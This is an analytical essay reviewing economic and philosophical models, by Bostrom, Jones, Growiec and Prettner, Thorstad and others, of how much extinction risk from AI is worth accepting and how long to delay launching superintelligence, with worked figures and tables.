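In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that "risk is not eliminated by waiting" and that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but it also quotes the paper's statement that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk. The paper's main results concern speeding up all technology at once, so they do not rule out slowing AI while speeding up vaccines. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that their conclusions were not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

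Their more hopeful results also require governments to respond sensibly to danger. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of conquest can lead countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner add that if AI systems with fixed goals take control before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, the spending on safety may never happen. Since competition is one of the main reasons companies give for building AI quickly, growth alone seems a weak reason to expect the danger to pass.

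### How likely the safe future has to be

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has objected that nobody needs to show that the time of perils is real, or even probable. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes his argument that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the expected stakes high. If the safe future lasts a billion years, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100,000 centuries. Someone who gives that future a 1 per cent chance should value the same cut at 1,000 centuries, compared with a twentieth of a century in the simple model with a 20 per cent risk.

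At one in a million, the value falls to a tenth of a century, but only if future centuries are no better than this one. Bostrom's more conservative estimate is that a settled supercluster would hold 10¹³ times the present population, enough to offset a far smaller probability. In an online discussion, Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils makes reducing existential risk astronomically valuable.

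Thorstad replies that such probabilities need evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and most of these deserve a probability close to zero. The highest estimates require a time of perils, which combines several strong claims: that the risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, that it will fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He also warns that longtermists repeatedly appeal to small probabilities, to cover doubts about ethics and decision theory as well as the future, and that each appeal further reduces the expected value.

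Chappell answered in the comments that his numbers were only illustrative, and that eternal carols are far less credible than a time of perils. He also pointed out that Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which does not show that its probability is negligible. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that calling humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely would be overconfident.

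Chappell is right that if the arguments on both sides are inconclusive, putting the probability of a time of perils at one in a million needs as much defence as putting it at one in ten. For someone who decides by expected value, even a modest chance of such a period then restores most of Bostrom's case for patience.

### If only AI can end the danger

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside one reason to believe in a time of perils, the possibility that AI will end it, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the argument, likewise rejects only the arguments "which do not appeal to AI".

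Suppose the other arguments do fail, and only aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts as people intend, can make humanity safe. The case for caution and the case for building AI then rest on the same premise. Suppose also that existential risk without AI stays at 2 per cent a century for ever, which gives humanity an expected future of 49 centuries, and that with aligned AI the future lasts ten million centuries. If the only alternative is never to build AI, humanity should accept a risk of up to 99.9995 per cent that the transition to AI ends in catastrophe. But the future is so long that each percentage point cut from that risk adds 100,000 expected centuries, so humanity should take great care over how and when it builds AI. If it waits a century, it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving to build AI later. If the transition risk is 20 per cent now, waiting is worthwhile as long as it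 brings that risk below about 18.4 per cent.

Someone who holds this premise can think AI is indispensable and still want it to come late. As in Binder's model, the best time to build it then depends on the background risk and on how quickly AI becomes safer. The two are connected, because a world united enough to enforce a long ban on AI might also be good at preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

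The premise is far from certain. If better institutions or economic growth could also end the danger, humanity would have much less reason to accept a large risk from AI. If nothing can end it, including AI, humanity's future is probably short whatever happens. The choice then depends mostly on what AI would do for people alive now and in the next few centuries.

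## What people alive today stand to gain or lose

Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves much faster than it has. For someone who holds a person-affecting view, this makes the future without AI look bleak even if humanity would flourish. In a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom calculates how much AI risk such a person should accept. His results favour speed far more than "Astronomical Waste" did because he leaves out everyone who may never exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as infinite ethics and the idea that we live in a simulation.

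Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people are not safe if they decline to play, since about 170,000 already die every day. He replies to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that everyone also dies if nobody does. He instead compares people today to a heart patient considering surgery, who has to ask how long they would live without it, how much better life would be after it, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. He models the same questions for AI.

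### Now or never

The average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would produce treatments that hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

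(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This is the threshold formula with G at 1,400 years, W at 40 and B at 0. If success also makes each year of life q times as good, 1,400 becomes 1,400q. The table gives the threshold for two lifespans.

| Years left if AI succeeds | Life as good as now | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
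| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A person who expects AI to cure ageing has an enormous threshold, even if they expect no other improvement. The threshold is much lower for someone who expects only 20 extra years, unless they also expect life to become far better.

Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent is the risk at which launching at once and never launching give the same life expectancy. He does not present it as a risk that anyone should accept, and most of his paper concerns the choice between launching now and launching later. He writes that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. He had also planned to include an impersonal analysis, but left it for future work that he admits "might never get done".

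### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r, so that after t years it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Life expectancy with a launch at time t is then

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400.

The first part is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

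(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (0.07 per cent).

This rule is almost the same as the one in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but it uses each person's own chance of dying instead of humanity's background risk. If the transition risk shrinks by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own lifespans should go ahead once it falls to 19 per cent. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

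The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

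Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success by a hundredth, to 50.5 per cent, which doesn't make up for a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success by a tenth, to 55 per cent, and is well worth it. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the risk is down to 5 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two, so there is almost nothing to gain from waiting a third. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to remove most of the risk soon.

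However, Bostrom's model exaggerates how much people lose by a short wait. He assumes a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year at every age, which gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that death rate in his formula, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is 6 per cent instead of 19. The true best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. The now-or-never threshold stays at 97 per cent, since it depends only on how long people live in total.

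In "Astronomical Waste", lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years. For people who care only about their own lifespans and face a 20 per cent risk, the same reduction is worth a delay of only about six months in Bostrom's model, or a little under two years when the model is corrected to use the actual death rate.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

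People may value the year 3000 less than next year, even if they expect to be alive for both. Bostrom therefore tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so each year of life counts for about 3 per cent less than the year before. He then makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. Finally, he adds diminishing marginal utility, so that ten more years are worth less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. The table shows the results as each assumption is added to the previous ones. The waits are Bostrom's and assume a risk that falls by a tenth a year. The thresholds follow from his formulas.

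| Assumptions | Acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing marginal utility | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The discount rate has by far the largest effect on the threshold. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 undiscounted years, while one of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life that justified a 97 per cent risk without discounting is then worth less than twice the life people already expect.

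The better people expect life to be after the launch, the sooner it makes sense to launch, but only up to a point. With the same discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34 per cent, because a short wait would improve the chance of reaching it. The quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatience is a reason to launch later if people expect only a longer life, because most of the extra years are far away, but a reason to launch sooner if they also expect a much better life, because every year of waiting delays it.

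Bostrom accounts for diminishing marginal utility using health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. He makes a life's value proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74. Doubling that total makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse a coin flip between doubling it and dying immediately. This much caution delays the launch by a year or two in the cases shown, and people still go ahead at a risk of about one in five. But the estimates come from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they apply to lives of a thousand years.

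### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom also considers the case where superintelligence is still some years away and safety research speeds up once it arrives. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can test the superintelligent system itself and use its abilities in their research. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before the system exists. It then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that.

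Suppose the system is five years away and would carry a 50 per cent risk if it were ready today. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, it will be 39 per cent when the system is ready. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, which covers both periods of fast progress and lowers the risk to 20 per cent. If developers could build the system sooner, they should build it immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be higher, at 26 per cent, but the launch would come five years earlier. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

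Hurrying is much less attractive if the pause might not happen, because developers who rushed to build the system and then launched it straight away would face the full 50 per cent risk. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he reckons current leads are a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in this example. A longer pause would need an agreement between rivals or government action, which he thinks could push AI work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

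The rates of progress are also guesses, and nobody would know the risk so precisely. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the model. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass a test four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning.

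If the system is five years away, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. If it is ready now, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15 to 17 per cent. Developers do better with the tests in both cases because they can launch early when the results are good and hold back when they are bad. The benefit disappears if developers would launch whatever the results.

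### Old and young, rich and poor

No launch date suits everyone. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone who expects to live for another 10 years should want to launch in about four months, and someone who expects another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. The real gap is probably wider, because a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes AI would give everyone, and so would lose hardly any life expectancy by waiting the first few years.

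People with hard lives also have less to lose. If AI added 20 years to life, a comfortable person whose life would get no better should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, while someone whose life would become ten times better should accept up to 93 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and well off. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

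Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. This view gives extra weight to the interests of the old and the poor, which makes the best launch date earlier. The argument assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. Bostrom says little about this, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would gain from AI.

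Bostrom also considers a view that favours the young, which he calls the "full cup": dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from AI, the young would risk losing the normal lifespan they can expect, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but it is weaker evidence that they would value another thousand years, or risk their grandchildren's lives to get them.

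### Barnett's argument from predictability

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view to see what follows from it. Barnett argued in January 2026 that people should judge AI by its effects on those now alive because nobody can predict its effects on later generations. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, and that no government would enter a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. He sees no reason to treat AI differently, partly because he thinks AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. He therefore sees the danger as mainly to the eight billion people alive today, and weighs it against what AI could do for them.

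Barnett also observes that the danger and the benefits have the same source, since an AI able to kill everyone with advanced nanotechnology could also use it to cure ageing. This is a good reason to expect large benefits if AI goes well, but it isn't evidence about how likely that is.

Barnett would accept a year's delay in AI if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay that lowered it by one. Both choices fit Bostrom's model, in which cutting the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth a delay of about five years. Barnett's estimate that a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths seems too high, since about 620 million people die in ten years at the present rate, and AI could not save them all. But lowering the risk to eight billion people by one point would prevent only 80 million expected deaths, so the correction does not change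 his refusal of the longer delay.

Someone with these priorities could still support a pause of several years if it made AI much safer. Barnett favours acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. People can learn this way only from failures that humanity survives, so the argument applies to extinction only if smaller accidents give enough warning. A commenter called titotal agreed that society adapts to a technology by using it, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Barnett's support for acceleration therefore depends mostly on his low estimate of the risk and, unlike Bostrom's calculations, does not require anyone to accept a large risk.

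### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of promoting a reckless policy while leaving himself able to disown it by saying he was only working out the consequences of one ethical view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when analysis that might point the other way could come too late. He fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally, and that the calculations will encourage Dario Amodei of Anthropic to press ahead.

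He also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He offers no survey evidence, and very little exists beyond the Effective Altruism Forum's tiny poll.

Häggström proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, although it compares developing superintelligence to surgery, which requires the patient's permission. When the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the comments on the paper, Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should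 make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a patient who accepts a risky operation endangers only themselves, whereas launching superintelligence would put the people who refused at the same risk as those who agreed.

As Häggström notes, Bostrom's model sometimes favours launching at once even at a 95 per cent risk, but only in its simplest version and only if safety never improves. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

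### Children and the continuation of the world

Kulveit also objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and they want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and a young man might accept an earlier one for his parents'. He thinks that AI could make the world easier to understand, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he has not written.

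That last answer is a large concession, because a wish for humanity to continue is a preference that living people have, and a full account of their interests would include it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, called the narrower view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He is confident that they would call it a catastrophe, though nothing is wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

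Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible mixture of ethical views, though he does not accept it as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad. In that study, however, far more people regarded it as uniquely bad after being reminded to consider the long term.

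Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results. One reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people do best to wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent, and their life expectancy would be 1,008 years.

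### Long lives for a few

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom remarks that p could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. In his simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is then no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. A reader objected that almost anyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet the gamble is arguably worse, because it may leave nobody alive, whereas the survivors of the killing could have descendants.

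Bostrom answered that he had not meant the now-or-never model to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. They could reject the massacre because it enriches some people at others' expense, and still accept a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. But the reader's argument also applies to the later models. If a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Anyone who would refuse to sacrifice a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer has to explain why this gamble is better. An aversion to inequality is a weak reason to prefer an outcome with no survivors.

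Other commenters think some outcomes would be worse than death. If a few people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude and use the same medical technology to prolong it. If that outcome were as bad as success is good, B would be −1,400 years instead of 0, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

### Whether AI would cure ageing

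All these thresholds depend on how much longer AI would allow people to live. A delay in the cure would make little difference. Under Bostrom's assumptions, if treatments arrived 20 years after the launch, about 60 per cent of people would live to receive them, and the threshold would fall from 97 to 95 per cent. The thresholds depend far more on whether the cure comes at all, and whether it could come without superintelligence.

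Several readers complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. Suppose a person has a one in four chance of living to benefit from such a breakthrough, and that it would give them 1,400 years, as superintelligence would. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 380 years instead of 40, and the now-or-never threshold would drop to 73 per cent.

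Bostrom agrees that better medicine would be a reason to wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AI in 50 years, when it would be much safer and most people now alive could still expect to see it. In one of his scenarios, the AI system already exists and launching it at once would carry an 80 per cent risk. With today's death rate, the best pause is 6 years. If the death rate fell before launch to the level he expects after a successful one, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 at half the discount rate.

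He doubts that the breakthrough will come soon, because longevity research has made slow progress. He hopes, though, that AI short of superintelligence might help. Barnett is more sceptical about specialised medical AI. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks curing ageing will take general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work, and that the abilities that make such systems useful also make them dangerous.

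## Economic models of growth against extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. Economists more often start from income and ask how large a risk of extinction faster growth could justify. They imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who tries to maximize everyone's total wellbeing. The planner has an AI that speeds up growth but may kill everyone, and must choose whether to use it, or how long to run it. No such planner exists, and *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can make the decision collectively "a big if". But the models make it possible to compare different hopes for AI on a single scale.

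### What another doubling of income is worth

The results depend on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists usually describe this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion. Utility is a number for how good a person's life is, and a parameter called γ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a further dollar to them, and every doubling adds the same amount of utility. Economists call this case logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth.

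*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, revised for publication in 2024) puts death on the same scale by starting from the value that Americans place on safety. A typical figure is $10 million per life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes. If death counts as 0 and c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, utility is 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. Both formulas give 6 for the average American today.

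The table shows the largest risk of immediate death that such a person should accept in exchange for a permanent rise in consumption, if the alternative is to keep living as they do now.

| Consumption multiplied by | Utility if γ is 1 | Acceptable risk | Utility if γ is 2 | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.69 | 10% | 6.50 | 8% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 19% | 6.75 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 54% | 6.999 | 14% |
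| Infinity | Infinite | Any risk short of certainty | 7 | 14% |

With logarithmic utility, the tenth doubling adds 0.69, just like the first. If γ is 2, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001. Whenever γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. (In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely depends on the same condition.)

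### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the historical American rate, and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year it runs. He describes the two extinction rates he tries, 1 and 2 per cent, as "completely made up". The planner should keep the AI running as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate,

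where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. At the start, the left-hand side is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, money matters less to them and a year of life is worth more years of consumption. The planner stops when it is worth ten.

With logarithmic utility, the planner stops only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33 per cent. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the AI carries a risk of 2 per cent a year, the planner never starts it with either utility function, because 2 per cent × 6 is more than 10 per cent.

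Like Bostrom, Jones finds that poor people should be more willing to accept the risk from AI, in his case because extra consumption benefits them more. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year. Someone living on half the American average should then want to run the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 per cent, provided they share in the growth.

### Which kind of optimism matters

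Jones's other model is closer to the transition risk discussed earlier. The planner makes one permanent decision about whether to adopt AI, and the danger comes immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept. The first three rows are Jones's results, with γ = 1.01 approximating logarithmic utility, and the last two follow from his formulas.

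| What AI would bring | γ close to 1 | γ of 2 | γ of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Half the death rate, with growth still at 2% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Growth of 10%, when the alternative is no growth | 44% | 12% | 7% |

An optimist may expect AI to bring faster growth, expect it to bring longer lives, or expect a prosperous future without it. If γ is 2 or more, the hope of faster growth from AI hardly affects the acceptable risk. Infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if the alternative were no growth. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway and supplies half of that gain, so the acceptable risk is only one in fourteen.

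An AI that halved the death rate and did nothing for growth would justify an extinction risk of about a quarter, five times the risk justified by an AI that only raised growth to 10 per cent. Jones explains that death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which is what extinction would take away, whereas extra consumption is worth less the more people already have. Bostrom's thresholds are higher still because he assumes that AI would multiply people's remaining years by 35, not 2.

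The better the future people expect without AI, the less risk they should accept from it, as the threshold formula implies. If γ is 2, someone who expects total stagnation without AI, as Thiel does, should accept a 12 per cent risk for faster growth, compared with 5 per cent for someone who expects growth to continue. Even 12 per cent is well below the risk that longer lives would justify.

In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones gave the published version's results as 33 per cent with logarithmic utility, 2 per cent or less if γ is 2 or 3, and 25 per cent if AI also halves mortality. The figures for growth alone are slightly lower than in the working paper, but the pattern is the same.

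### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner who finds a risk acceptable may still want to pay a great deal to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

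In his main example, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the recommended spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

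Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

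The weak point in these estimates is the assumed effectiveness of the spending. In a rough calculation in March 2025, Jones assumed a 1 per cent risk and that raising spending by 1 per cent would cut that risk by 0.01 per cent of its size. In July he assumed a 0.1 per cent risk and spending ten times as effective. Both versions justify spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP, but nobody has evidence to choose between them, and his slides list the effectiveness of such spending as an open question.

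### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, revised April 2026) compares several ways AI might take over the economy. In the best case, called cornucopia, AI pursues human flourishing forever and the economy grows by 5 to 40 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent if humans stay in charge. In the others, AI kills everyone immediately, kills everyone at a known later date, or creates a danger that increases as the economy grows.

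Their main example assumes a γ of 1.5 (they call it θ), growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 per cent. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner should go ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly danger rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should essentially never go ahead.

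The table shows how the limit on immediate risk changes with γ. The fourth column gives the value of life implied by Growiec and Prettner's results. The last column gives the limit recalculated with Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged.

| γ | Limit with 5% growth | Limit with 30% growth | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit with 30% growth and Jones's value of life |
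|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty | 3 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 9% | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Once γ is above 1, even growth of 40 per cent a year hardly raises the limit, for the same reason as in Jones's model. But the limits are extremely low mostly because Growiec and Prettner treat death as equivalent to living at the minimum level of consumption needed for survival. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that an American who spends $40,000 a year could survive on less than a dollar a year. On this scale, the value of life today is already so close to its maximum that growth can add almost nothing.

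Jones's scale has the opposite problem. If γ is 2, his utility function turns negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this implies that a large share of the world's population have lives worse than death. Such a simple curve doesn't seem able to describe both rich and poor people. On both scales, tolerance for risk falls sharply once γ exceeds 1, but the limit is 0.28 per cent or 16 per cent depending on the value of life an economist chooses.

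Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety. With logarithmic utility and their usual growth and discount rates, removing a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever. Large as this is, it amounts to halving consumption three times, which growth of 30 per cent a year would make up for in about seven years. People would pay this out of the wealth of cornucopia, so it is a poor guide to what today's economy could afford.

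### Patience can raise or lower the limit

A low discount rate gives more weight to the distant future, which contains both the benefits of growth and everything that extinction would destroy. It can therefore either raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting for growth. The next table gives some of Growiec and Prettner's results for growth of 30 per cent.

| Yearly discount rate | Limit on immediate risk if γ is 1 | Limit on immediate risk if γ is 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction if γ is 1.5 |
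|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

If extinction comes late, patience always makes AI less attractive, because a patient planner cares more about the lost centuries. For an immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept more danger, but their figures support this only when γ is 1 or less. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the gap in utility between a fast-growing and a slow-growing economy widens forever, so patience makes AI more attractive. If γ is 1.5, utility has an upper limit, and slow growth also brings people close to it eventually. For a patient planner, AI then gets people there only a little sooner, and extinction could prevent them from getting there at all.

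Longer lives can reverse the effect of a lower discount rate. If γ is 2 and people live no longer than before, cutting the discount rate in Jones's model lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7 to 3 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. The birth rate stays the same in his model while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster for ever and a patient planner values all the additional people. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The population then doubles only once, and a planner who doesn't discount at all should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

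Both examples assume that the population can grow as people live longer. If births fell as much as deaths, the population would follow the same path as before, and Jones's formula would again give 3 per cent. On an impersonal view, one long life would replace two shorter ones. The case for accepting a large risk to extend life is therefore strongest on a person-affecting view, or for someone who expects the population to grow.

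### Growth and safety while waiting

Jones's cut-offs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, and he acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower. Suppose that γ is 2 and that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent without lengthening lives. The cut-off is then 4.9 per cent, so a planner who faces a 4 per cent risk of extinction should go ahead if the only alternative is never to adopt AI. But if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the planner does best to wait about 11 years, until the risk is 1.3 per cent.

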